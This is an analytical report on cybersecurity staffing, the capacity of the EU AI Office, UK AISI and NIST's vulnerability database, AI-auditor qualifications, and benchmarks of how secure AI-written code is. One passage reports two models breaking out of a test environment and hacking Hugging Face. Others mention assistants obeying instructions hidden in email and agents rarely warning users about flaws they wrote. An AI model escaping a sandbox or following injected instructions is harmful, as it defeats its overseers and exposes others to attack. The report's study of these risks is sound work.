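The staffing needs that companies report still matter for the backlog of unfixed flaws. If a company needs fifteen people to keep up with its flaws and pays for ten, flaws accumulate whether or not it lists the other five jobs as vacancies. But training more people won't help that company, because it has no money to hire them.

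### Job advertisements, pay and layoffs

Advertised jobs are closer to funded demand. A review published by NCSES, the US government's statistics centre for science and engineering, treats current openings as short-term demand, separate from projections of long-term growth. Openings are also difficult to count. AFCEA's *Is the Cyber Workforce Shortage a Myth?* cites an older figure from the website CyberSeek of more than 450,000 US openings, but also cites an expert at the US agency CISA who says that plenty of workers are available.

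The staffing firm CyberSN has counted US job advertisements since 2023, removing duplicates. The first two columns of figures below come from its *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), and the third is the difference between them.

| Year | January–September | Full year | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 273,498 | 353,368 | 79,870 |
| 2024 | 244,911 | 338,138 | 93,227 |
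| 2025 | 320,210 | 392,356 | 72,146 |
| 2026 | 235,786 | – | – |

Job advertisements fell by 26% between the first nine months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026) points out that 2025 was an unusually strong year and that the 2026 total is only about 4% below 2024. So the data don't show a collapse, but they are hard to reconcile with a general, worsening shortage.

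Advertisements for AI security engineers, by contrast, more than tripled, though to only about 2,400, or 1% of the total. SANS's head of research, Rob Lee, reported finding more than 2,500 such advertisements on job platforms on a single day in March 2026. A one-day total should be far smaller than a nine-month total, so the two counts must be based on different definitions of the job or different treatment of duplicates. On either count, the market for people with this job title is small, but many people without the title also do the work, including security engineers who audit an AI system once a quarter.

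Some of the remaining demand has shifted to jobs that don't involve fixing flaws. Governance, risk and compliance roles, which involve tracking risks and answering to auditors and regulators, grew from 9.4% of advertisements in 2023 to 14.8% in 2026. Advertisements for penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, fell by nearly half in a year. The advertisements don't show whether AI tools, tight budgets or something else caused the fall. Penetration testers have much of the experience needed to check an AI-found vulnerability, so employers who need this work may find some of them available.

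The AI Workforce Consortium, a Cisco-founded group of companies, gives a more optimistic picture than CyberSN, based on Indeed and Cornerstone listings in the G7 countries. *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* (Coker, 2026) reports the group's findings that demand for security roles rose by 9.5% in the six months to March 2026, and that the share of advertisements requiring AI skills doubled from 14.2% to 28.5%. CyberSN found that 14.6% of its US advertisements mentioned AI in the first nine months of 2026, a slightly smaller share than a year earlier, although the monthly share had reached 20% by September.

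Timing doesn't easily explain the disagreement. CyberSN's count for October to December 2025 was 23% lower than a year earlier, and its counts for January, February and March 2026 were each lower than in the same month of 2025. The two groups cover different countries, use different sources and probably count different phrases as AI skills. An employer that requires "AI skills" in an advertisement may only want somebody comfortable with a chatbot.

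Pay normally rises quickly when employers compete for too few people, but the raises reported in ISC2's 2025 survey look mostly like those of an ordinary labour market. In the past year, 20% of respondents had received no raise and 57% had received a raise of between 1% and 9%. Another 20% had received larger raises. That group could include the scarce specialists, but the published figures don't separate AI security staff from everyone else.

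Layoffs and hiring freezes also count against a general shortage. About a quarter of ISC2's respondents reported security layoffs at their organisations in 2025, and 39% reported hiring freezes. At organisations with at least 10,000 employees, 32% reported layoffs. It is unclear how many of the cuts were due to AI. In Barracuda's survey, 56% had seen workforce reductions linked to AI, but only 16% of SANS's respondents reported that AI had reduced headcount. Barracuda surveyed smaller organisations later in the year, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, and the wording of the questions may matter more.

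The best evidence of a real shortage is how long it takes to fill senior posts. SANS reports that 55% of senior hires take six months or longer. Jobs requiring at least 15 years' experience are the hardest to fill, named by 27% of respondents, while only 4% had trouble filling entry-level jobs. If a team's backlog grows by 20 flaws a month, a six-month delay adds another 120 before the new engineer arrives.

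### Too few people or too little money?

Employers give mixed reasons for the shortage. In ISC2's 2025 survey, 30% said they could not find people with the skills they needed, 29% lacked the budget to hire enough people, and 10% could find the right people but not afford them. A year earlier, lack of budget replaced lack of talent as the most common reason. These reasons probably overlap, since a company that pays too little will also have trouble finding candidates.

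Budget growth is unlikely to solve the shortage soon. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Drives Cybersecurity Investment as Security Budgets Remain Nearly Flat* (2026) reports that AI is the leading driver of new security spending while total budgets barely grow. When budgets are flat, money for AI tools has to come from other spending, possibly salaries. That could be a good trade if the tools save enough labour.

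Poor hiring practice also explains part of the difficulty. When Cisco asked security leaders in May 2026 what was hardest to find in entry-level candidates, 49% named hands-on experience with AI agents and 48% named technical depth. Coker says beginners often cannot meet such expectations. In SANS's survey, only 24% of organisations had clear career paths for security staff, and the share naming unclear progression as an obstacle to hiring rose from 9% to 32% in a year.

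In ISC2's data, teams name AI as their greatest skills need, but the five qualities that hiring managers most often look for are all non-technical, with problem-solving first. This may be sensible, because AI tools change so quickly that a manager might do better to hire someone who learns fast and then teach them about AI.

Training existing staff can fill the gap only if employers provide the training. The Linux Foundation found that 57% of organisations train existing staff to fill talent gaps, while 49% hire from outside. But in SANS's survey, only 38% of organisations gave staff comprehensive AI security training, and in ISC2's survey, only 28% of respondents said their employers allowed working time for professional development. ISC2 also found that 21% blamed their skills gaps on IT departments adopting new technology before anyone had learned to secure it. Those organisations will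 face a new gap with each product they adopt unless they train staff first.

How much training could achieve depends on the job. For supervising AI security tools, which takes less new knowledge, the main obstacles are probably time and money. A lack of qualified people is more plausible for auditing AI systems, though not because too few people want to learn. If ISC2's respondents were typical of the 5.5 million people in its 2024 workforce estimate, about 1.2 million people would be learning to audit them, hundreds of times the number of US advertisements for AI security engineers. But few of these learners will have audited many real systems, and that experience takes longer to gain than a certificate.

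The evidence therefore points more to a shortage of experienced specialists, made worse by tight budgets and too little time for training, than to a worldwide shortage of millions of workers.

### If AI does the junior work

Beginners in security have often started in a security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. They read alerts, discard the false ones and pass the rest to senior colleagues. AI tools do a growing share of this work. James Lyne, the head of SANS, warns that if too few people learn the basics now, the industry "won't have seniors and experts later".

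People who have investigated thousands of alerts learn to recognise false ones, and supervisors of AI tools need that judgement to notice when a tool is wrong. Of 856 professionals who already use AI at work, 80% told ISC2 (2026) that knowing when to override the AI's decisions was very important. The worry is that if AI takes over the routine cases, future supervisors may never get the practice they need to develop this judgement.

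Some evidence suggests that junior work is shrinking. ISC2's *Rethinking AI's Impact on Cybersecurity Roles* (2026), based on the same 856 people, found that 56% thought AI had reduced the need for entry-level positions over the past year, while 12% thought it had increased the need. In SANS's survey, security analyst was the job most often cut at organisations where AI had changed roles (32%). The AI Workforce Consortium found that advertisements for senior security jobs grew by 65%, while those for junior jobs grew by only 5.9%.

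That last figure is still an increase, so employers have not stopped recruiting beginners. In the ISC2 survey, 53% also believed that AI was creating new kinds of entry-level work. Barracuda found that AI-related cuts fell equally on entry-level and more senior staff, which suggests that AI is not eliminating only junior jobs. These are also mostly the opinions of people with established careers. In ISC2's main 2025 study, just 5% of respondents held entry-level or junior posts.

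Many employers had neglected junior recruitment before AI tools could do much of the work. In 2024, more than 30% of respondents to ISC2's survey said their teams had no entry-level staff. Budget cuts and a preference for experienced candidates can prevent a new generation of staff from entering the field, even if companies stop using AI tools.

Junior security work has never been the only way into the field. In ISC2's 2025 study, 56% of respondents had come from general IT jobs, but the share was only 38% among those aged 21 to 29, compared with about 65% among those over 45. Younger people therefore depend more on internships, degrees and first jobs in security, and would be hurt more if those jobs disappeared than their managers would have been.

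It is uncertain whether people need to process routine alerts to acquire good judgement. The Consortium recommends laboratory exercises in which students check and criticise the output of AI agents. Students might learn faster this way, because an exercise can contain more errors per hour than real work and the teacher knows the right answers. But they would miss the knowledge of a particular company's systems that analysts pick up on the job, and analysts often need that knowledge to recognise that a plausible alert is harmless.

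The effect on senior staff would also take a long time to appear. SANS's respondents find people with 15 years' experience hardest to recruit, and someone who starts work in 2026 will not reach that level until 2041. The present shortage of experts must therefore have other causes. The prediction of a future shortage depends on companies still needing about as many human supervisors by then, which is hard to judge while the tools are improving this quickly.

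## How many people public bodies and AI developers have to audit AI systems

Headcounts measure staffing more directly than surveys of what managers think of their teams, but few organisations publish them. The best figures are for the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government. The EU figures below come from Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, which quotes a reply by the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, to a question in the European Parliament. The AISI figures come from *Director AISI*, the institute's advertisement for a new head.

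| | EU AI Office | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Date of figures | 2026, before August | June 2026 |
| All staff | More than 140 | About 200 |
| Specialists | More than 40 in the AI safety unit | More than 100 technical staff |
| Work on models | Enforcing the rules for general-purpose models | Testing advanced models, often before release, and research |
| Power to demand access to a model | Yes, since 2 August 2026 | No |

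### The EU's AI Office

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, so it ends up in many products. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every company that provides one must document it and publish a summary of its training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of human control. The AI Office checks that providers comply, supervises some of the products built on the models, and handles complaints and tips from whistleblowers. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office has well over 100 responsibilities.

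The Office can demand documents, get access to a model for testing and order a company to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The published headcounts differ slightly. A European Commission web page lists more than 125 staff for the whole Office, fewer than Virkkunen told Parliament. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a September New York Times estimate of about 40 in the safety unit. Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which could mean as few as 21 people if the unit has 40.

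*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July that the EU's AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Nair, on the news site Forkast, describes a recruitment round for about 40 contract staff that closed on 8 September. If these are the same posts, most of the new team had not arrived when enforcement began. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* described an earlier plan for 53 extra staff, though some of them would have run a scheme for testing AI products under supervision.

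Senior posts were also hard to fill. In March 2026, GPAI Oversight, a website on the EU rules, listed the posts of head of the safety unit and chief scientific adviser as vacant. By August the Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as Lead Scientific Adviser. It can also consult a panel of 60 independent experts, which had only recently held its first meeting. The panel's members shouldn't be counted as staff.

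Critics want a much larger Office. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, who helped write the EU's code of practice for these models, have called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 in the Office altogether. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Like the staffing wishes behind ISC2's 4.8 million, these figures are opinions about how many people the work needs, but they at least concern one office with a defined list of duties.

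The Office's record is too short to show who is right. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to do so. A few lawyers can send such requests, but engineers may have to test the model to find out whether the answers are true.

Staff numbers were probably not the main obstacle in the best-known case so far. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post. But the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, as Uuk notes, so it was unclear whether the Office could have acted even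 with more staff.

### Who will check high-risk AI systems?

The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or identify people by their faces. Some of these systems need approval from a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has vetted to assess them. *Notification*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that only notified bodies may carry out these assessments under the Act.

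Standard Intelligence's *Notified bodies*, a commercial guide, says that countries had designated only a few notified bodies by early 2026 and that several had not yet set up the authority that designates them. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact for supervising AI products was, according to 高.

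Article 35 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies. The list will show how many bodies there are, but not how many qualified assessors each one has. The Act requires them to have enough staff with knowledge of the relevant AI systems, but sets no minimum number. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how the demands on an assessment body vary with the procedure that the Act assigns to a system.

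Two things make the delay less serious. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems can also assess their own systems, with biometric systems the main exception. Self-assessment reduces the need for outside auditors, but someone at each company still has to do the assessment, and nobody publishes a count of those people.

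### The UK's AI Security Institute

AISI has more than twice as many technical staff as the AI Office has people in its safety unit. It had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by March 2026, according to the annual report of the government department that runs it (DSIT, 2026). AISI started in November 2023, so it has tested a little over one model a month. Dividing staff by models would be misleading, because many of the staff research other subjects, including biological weapons and how to keep AI under human control.

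The AI Security Institute's cyber team builds practice networks and tests how far each model can get in attacking them, according to the institute's August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. It tests companies' unreleased models as well as models that anyone can download. These tests can show that a model is good at hacking. They don't audit a particular company's AI system, so they would not reveal, for example, that a hospital had given its AI agent permission to delete patient records.

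AISI cannot make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute relies on the goodwill of the leading developers, and that this arrangement has come under threat. They also credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. If developers stopped cooperating, it could test models only after release.

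The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how AISI asked in 2024 for exceptions to the rule of open competition because it could not find the skills it needed elsewhere in government. The candidates it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Commission let AISI hire a small number of people without open competition, provided they went through several technical and behavioural interviews, and later raised the limit. Such exceptions are for fixed periods, so AISI may regularly have to replace or rehire some of these specialists.

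Pay was the other obstacle. Most offers for the August vacancy fall between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top grade, a "technical allowance" of £70,395 nearly doubles the ordinary civil-service salary of £74,605. AI companies still offer more, and have advertised research engineering jobs at over $300,000 a year plus shares. Cavanaugh and Camilleri nevertheless think AISI has succeeded in recruiting top technical people, and its growth supports their view. Its staff can test models before release and influence government policy, which few private employers can offer. Neither the advertisement nor the annual report's overview covers how long staff stay, and high turnover would be the clearest sign that low pay was harming AISI.

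Money is now less of a constraint. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI in October. Somebody on the top technical grade costs about £167,000 a year, including the employer's pension contribution, so £120 million would pay for roughly 144 such people for five years. The real number will be lower because testing models also takes a lot of computing power.

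### American agencies and the vulnerability database

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. It was to test models through voluntary agreements with developers, so at that point it had the same weakness as the British AISI. There seems to be no official headcount to compare with those of the British and European bodies. CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards institute, which also runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

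The NVD, whose analysts add details to CVE records, is the clearest case of a public body running out of capacity. NIST said in April 2026 that the analysts had completed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but had still fallen behind. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, a period mostly before AI models became good at finding flaws.

NIST responded by prioritising records of three kinds of flaws: those that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as exploited in real attacks; those in software that the federal government uses; and those in software that a 2021 presidential order classes as critical. This is sensible for a team that cannot do everything, but it favours the federal government's needs. NIST may not add details about a flaw in a program popular with small businesses until attackers have exploited it and CISA has listed it.

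CISA shrank from about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 by the end of the year, according to widely reported figures. The agency also works on physical security and emergency communications, so these totals don't show how many vulnerability staff left. But NIST's first criterion depends on CISA's list, so delays at CISA would also delay the NVD.

Britain's October package includes £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which will use AI tools to look for more vulnerabilities in infrastructure and across the economy. The announcement gives more detail about the search than about the repairs, which the operators of the affected systems will presumably have to make.

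### AI developers and independent evaluators

AI developers disclose much less about their staff than public bodies do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish long reports on how they tested each new model, but they usually leave out how many people did the testing, how long they had and how many worked on security. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company's testing staff are growing as fast as the number of models and products they have to examine.

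A headcount alone would be of limited use because "safety and security" staff could include people who do not audit AI systems, such as those who train models to refuse dangerous requests or protect the company's servers. It would be more useful to know how many people can delay a release because of what they found, and how many days they typically get to examine the finished model.

METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known independent groups that test advanced models, each had well under 100 staff in 2025. They recruit from the same few people as AISI, the AI Office and the developers. Transformer reports that the AI Office's early hires included one person from Google and another from AISI. Hires like these give one organisation more staff but don't increase the total number of auditors in the field.

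### What qualifies an AI auditor?

Anyone can call themselves an AI auditor without a licence, but several qualifications exist. In 2025 ISACA, a professional association for auditors of computer systems, introduced its Advanced in AI Audit certificate for people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. The multiple-choice exam covers AI governance, AI operation and audit methods. Some courses train people to audit against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001.

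These qualifications mainly cover whether an organisation has suitable policies, records and responsibilities. This matters because an organisation can't secure AI agents it doesn't know it is running. But a company could keep excellent records and still use an AI assistant that obeys instructions hidden in an email.

Practical exams are closer to the work. For the Offensive Security Certified Professional certificate, a well-established qualification for penetration testers, candidates get almost 24 hours to break into machines on a practice network. Training companies have begun to offer similar exams for attacks on AI systems. A pass shows that the holder can find flaws an examiner has planted, but not how many they would miss in an unfamiliar product, or whether they would test a language model often enough to catch a failure that occurs three times in a hundred.

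Researchers could test whether certified auditors perform better by giving certified and uncertified auditors the same AI systems with known flaws, then comparing how many flaws each group finds and how many false alarms it raises. No existing certificate or standard appears to be based on such a test. AISI does not seem to rely on certificates when hiring. In its August advertisement for a manager, it asks for a record of running technical projects, and applicants do a take-home exercise and then defend it in an interview. The Civil Service Commission describes a similar reliance on technical interviews for AISI's specialists.

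### Are small expert teams enough?

AISI's advertisement describes "a small, high-performing team inside government" that can keep pace with billion-dollar companies. There is a good argument for a small team. Millions of people use the same few advanced models, so one competent test can benefit all of them. AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which saves other testers from building their own. And a regulator with legal powers can require developers to do most of the testing, then check a sample of it.

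The argument is much weaker for the systems that companies build from these models. Each company connects a model to its own data and chooses its own permissions, so testing the model reveals little about whether the company's system is secure. These systems far outnumber the models, and they change whenever somebody adds a tool or a database. AI can help inspect them, but somebody who knows the company still has to decide what each agent should be allowed to do.

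The NVD also shows the limits of making a small team more productive. Its analysts processed 45% more records than ever before, but NIST still had to stop covering everything. A team testing 30 models is in a better position, because the number of leading developers grows slowly. Even so, 100 specialists would not be too many if developers release several models a month and each needs tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The workload looks excessive for a few dozen people at the AI Office, who must also build legal cases against some of the world's richest companies.

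## Experiments on the security of AI-written code

The amount of checking and repair that AI creates for security staff depends partly on how often AI-written code contains flaws. Researchers measure this by giving AI models coding tasks with known security pitfalls. The rates of secure code published in 2026 range from about 15% to 73%, and much of that variation comes from differences in test design.

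### How the tests work

In one task from *BaxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Mark Vero and colleagues, a model writes the server side of an online calculator. A functional test sends the calculator 3 + 4 − 2 and expects 5. Security tests then send inputs that a secure calculator would reject. One is a command instead of a sum, which tests whether the server will run an attacker's code. Another is 10\*\*10\*\*10, a number about ten billion digits long, which tests whether calculating it will exhaust the server's resources.

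It takes less work to run a scanner, a program that reads code without running it and looks for patterns known to be insecure. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) notes that scanners miss insecure code that matches none of their rules. They can also flag code that is harmless in context. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but a failed one doesn't prove that the code is secure, because nobody can try every possible input. Attack-based tests therefore tend to make code look safer than it is.

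Security scores also depend on how testers count programs that don't work. A broken program may resist every attack because it does nothing. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 80 work and 40 both work and resist attack. The score is 40% if testers divide by all programs, 50% if they divide by working programs, and 60% if they divide by all programs but also count the 20 broken ones as secure. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on secure code generation, rejects counting broken programs as secure. It found that the technique with the best security score among working programs often achieved that score by breaking programs that had worked.

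The size of the task also affects how often code is judged insecure. Some tests check one function for one type of flaw, but a complete application can have flaws in a dozen places, and most benchmarks count it as insecure if any attack succeeds.

### Veracode's scanner tests

Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, has tested models since 2025. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four types of flaw. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment describing it. Each function has a safe and an unsafe implementation, and the prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode then runs its own scanner on the code.

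The flaw types include SQL injection, weak encryption, cross-site scripting and log injection. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script into a page that other people will open. In log injection, an attacker's text creates false entries in a program's log.

The first edition of Veracode's test series covered more than 100 models, and 45% of their answers contained a security flaw, an average pass rate of 55%, according to Help Net Security's *AI can write your code*. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported an average of 56% in July 2026, although nearly all of the code compiled. In October, Veracode (2026) announced the "first meaningful gain" since the series began. The average had risen to 62%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

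The breakdown by flaw type looks much less encouraging. The 2025 figures below come from ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*, and the July and October 2026 figures from Vonk (2026), *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*. The fifth row is the simple mean of the four above it.

| Security pass rate | 2025 | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
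|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption | 85.6% | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 80.4% | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 13.5% | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Mean of the four | 47.9% | 49% | 49.3% | 50.4% |
| Published average | 55% | 55% | 56% | 62% |

The last two rows should match, because the design has the same number of tasks for each flaw type, but they differ in every edition. Vonk noticed the mismatch in the October results and could not explain it. The published average probably covers only the newest models, while the breakdown also includes older ones. Vonk confirmed that 62% is the mean score of the 18 models on October's leaderboard. In July, models specialised for coding averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%, so the published 56% can't be the average for the two groups together.

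If this explanation is right, the table leaves out much of the newest models' progress. To score 73% overall, even a model that passed every encryption and SQL task would have to pass 46% of the remaining tasks, about three times the rate in the table. Veracode reports that the pass rate for log injection has stayed at around 12%. If that is true of the joint leaders, they must have passed at least 80% of the cross-site scripting tasks.

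The rise from 56% to 62% is also hard to interpret, since Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October. Comparing successive models from one developer is more informative. eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* gives Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 62% in the July edition, 11 points below Opus 5.5's score in October. Veracode's October release gives the previous high as 68%, but Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini. The best score therefore rose by one point in a year, less than the 1.25 points that a single task is worth on the 80-task test.

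Veracode has a commercial reason to stress the remaining failures. Its July release recommends several Veracode products, and Vonk notes that the October post favours a mid-priced model plus Veracode's scanner over the best model without checks. The company also tests models without a coding agent's tools or human review. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but it doesn't measure the security of the code that a careful team would release.

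In its spring update, Veracode argued that current language models can't reliably follow data through a program, which they must do to avoid cross-site scripting and log injection flaws. The flaws AI found in Ghost and Firefox suggest that this isn't a general limit. When asked to find flaws, Claude followed a visitor's text into Ghost's database query. Models may fail to do the same analysis when asked to write a feature.

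### Tests of working programs

Models score lower on benchmarks that require code to both work and be secure. On *BaxBench*, 62% of the best model's programs were wrong or insecure, and attacks succeeded against around half of all working programs. These results are from 2025, and newer models have mostly been tested on other benchmarks.

*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a study in which Ilya Kabanov tested four models on 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. Checkmarx, which sells code security, paid for the study but says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tests six agents on 450 tasks in seven languages. *ai coding agent security benchmark*, a blog post by the software company Uvik, summarises the Agent Security League, a leaderboard of 24 combinations of coding tool and model.

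| Test | Code works | Code works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| *BaxBench*, 2025 | – | 38% (best model) |
| Kabanov, July 2026 | 83–95% | 24–36% |
| Agent Security League, August 2026 | 72.9% (median) | 14.8% (median), 29.0% (best) |
| *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, October 2026 | 73.6–91.3% | 25.1% (best) |

In every row of the table, far more of the code works than is secure. In Kabanov's study, an earlier generation of models had solved only 44–61% of the tasks. Newer models write working code for far more of them, but most of their answers still contain the flaw that the task was designed to expose. The table doesn't show that models got worse after 2025, because the rows use different tasks and designers of new benchmarks tend to look for tasks that current models fail.

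A plausible cause of this gap is that an agent can run its program, see an error and try again until the program works. A security flaw usually produces no error, because safe and unsafe versions give the same output for ordinary input. Veracode similarly says that training rewards models for code that passes functional tests.

The failures look systematic rather than random. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* presents each of its 150 scenarios as three tasks of different scope. An agent that passed 25.1% of tasks at random would pass all three versions in less than 2% of scenarios, but the best agent did so in 12%. It seems to avoid certain flaws consistently and miss others repeatedly, so a reviewer can concentrate on the ones it misses.

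### How old flaws breed new ones

BaxBench programs are written from scratch, but programmers mostly add to existing code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested whether flaws in existing code lead agents to write similar flaws. They kept each task the same and changed only the security of the surrounding code.

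The first experiment had 96 tasks, made from 24 web applications in four programming frameworks. The agent had to build an application in a folder beside up to five finished ones, none of which it needed. In one version of the project the finished applications were secure, in another the researchers had removed their protections, and in a third there were no finished applications. The agent succeeded only if its application passed every functional test and resisted every attack.

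The second experiment used 20 places in five real C and C++ projects where a memory-safety flaw had once existed. Such a flaw lets a program read or write outside the memory it should be using, often because the code doesn't check a length. The researchers blanked out the code at each place, described what it should do and asked the agent to fill it in. They prepared two versions of each task, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project was mostly secure and one in which it was mostly insecure. An answer succeeded if the project compiled and an attack on the original flaw failed.

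GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were tested in both experiments, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tested only on the C and C++ tasks. The models made three attempts at each web task and five at each C or C++ task, and the score was the share of all attempts that succeeded.

| Comparison, with no extra instructions | Average change in successes | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
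| Web: insecure neighbours instead of none | −3.4 points | −2.1 to −4.5 |
| Web: secure neighbours instead of none | +4.4 points | +1.4 to +9.0 |
| C/C++: insecure similar code instead of secure | −35.4 points | −25.0 to −49.0 |

In their summary, Sun and colleagues give figures of 3.4% for web applications and 35.4% for C and C++ projects, but the first compares insecure code with no code and the second compares it with secure code. When the comparison is with secure code in both cases, the web figure is 7.8 points. The difference is still large, probably because an agent can ignore a neighbouring web application but must study a C project to write a missing part of it. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% of its C and C++ attempts when the similar code was secure and 42% when it was not. In one task, it copied a length check from a neighbouring file but omitted the check when that file lacked it.

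The C and C++ result applies to flaws that can be fixed inside a single function, in projects with similar code elsewhere. The researchers started from 1,507 known flaws, kept only those that met these conditions, then checked about 50 by hand to select 20. An agent writing code with no close precedent would have less to copy. In the web experiment, neighbouring code had little effect when its flaws were of a kind that didn't apply to the task, so insecure surroundings don't seem to make agents write less secure code in general.

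Instructions changed how much the agents copied from the surrounding code. When the prompt told them to follow the project's existing style, a common and sensible request, the C and C++ gap grew to between 39 and 55 points. A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code and a general reminder to follow good security practice each narrowed the gap for every model, but it remained between 11 and 32 points. The reminder raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 100% when the surrounding code was secure, but only to 68% when it was insecure.

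In the web experiment, the warning reduced the harm from insecure neighbouring code more than the instruction to follow the existing style did, but it also reduced the benefit from secure neighbouring code. The agents apparently relied less on all existing code, whether or not it was secure.

Sun and colleagues then asked three of the models to review their own flawed C and C++ code for bugs. On average, the models identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, they cited similar insecure code elsewhere 76.5% of the time. The controlled comparison supports this explanation, although a model's account of its own behaviour may be wrong. The models seldom mentioned the problem without being asked. Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of its flawed attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

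This suggests that having the agent review its code before handing it over would be an easy remedy. But the researchers asked only about code that contained the flaw, so the 69.9% doesn't measure how often the models would report bugs in sound code. If they often did, the extra review would give people more reports to triage.

Sun and colleagues worry about a cycle in which each copied flaw becomes another example to copy. They tested only one step, but their numbers allow a rough estimate of where the cycle would lead. Suppose the failure rate of new code rises in a straight line with *p*, the share of similar code that is insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, counting every failure as a flaw:

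*failure rate of new code = 9% + 49% × p*

If a project kept accepting such code, *p* would move towards 9% ÷ (1 − 0.49), or about 18%, the level at which new code is as bad as old code. Copying would therefore double the share of insecure code from 9% to 18%, where it would level off. A project that started above 18% would improve. With the web experiment's average gap of 7.8 points, copying would raise the share by less than a tenth.

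The estimate assumes a straight line and relies on 20 tasks where copying was easy. Still, it suggests that old flaws make AI-written code worse without causing runaway growth in new flaws. It also gives teams a further reason to clear their backlogs, since fixing an old flaw removes an example that agents would otherwise follow.

### Repeated revision

Developers often ask a model to improve the same code several times. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten pieces of C and Java code that they had checked for flaws. GPT-4o revised each piece ten times in a row for each of four kinds of request, which produced 400 versions. Scanners and human reviewers then looked for vulnerabilities.

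| Request | Vulnerabilities found | Of which critical |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make it faster | 124 | 37 |
| "Improve" it | 67 | 14 |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 |

Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds of requests to the model. In one chain of requests for speed, the model removed a length check in the first round and by the seventh had written its own memory manager, which had several serious flaws. Requests for better security caused harm in other ways, for example when the model replaced a standard encryption library with its own code.

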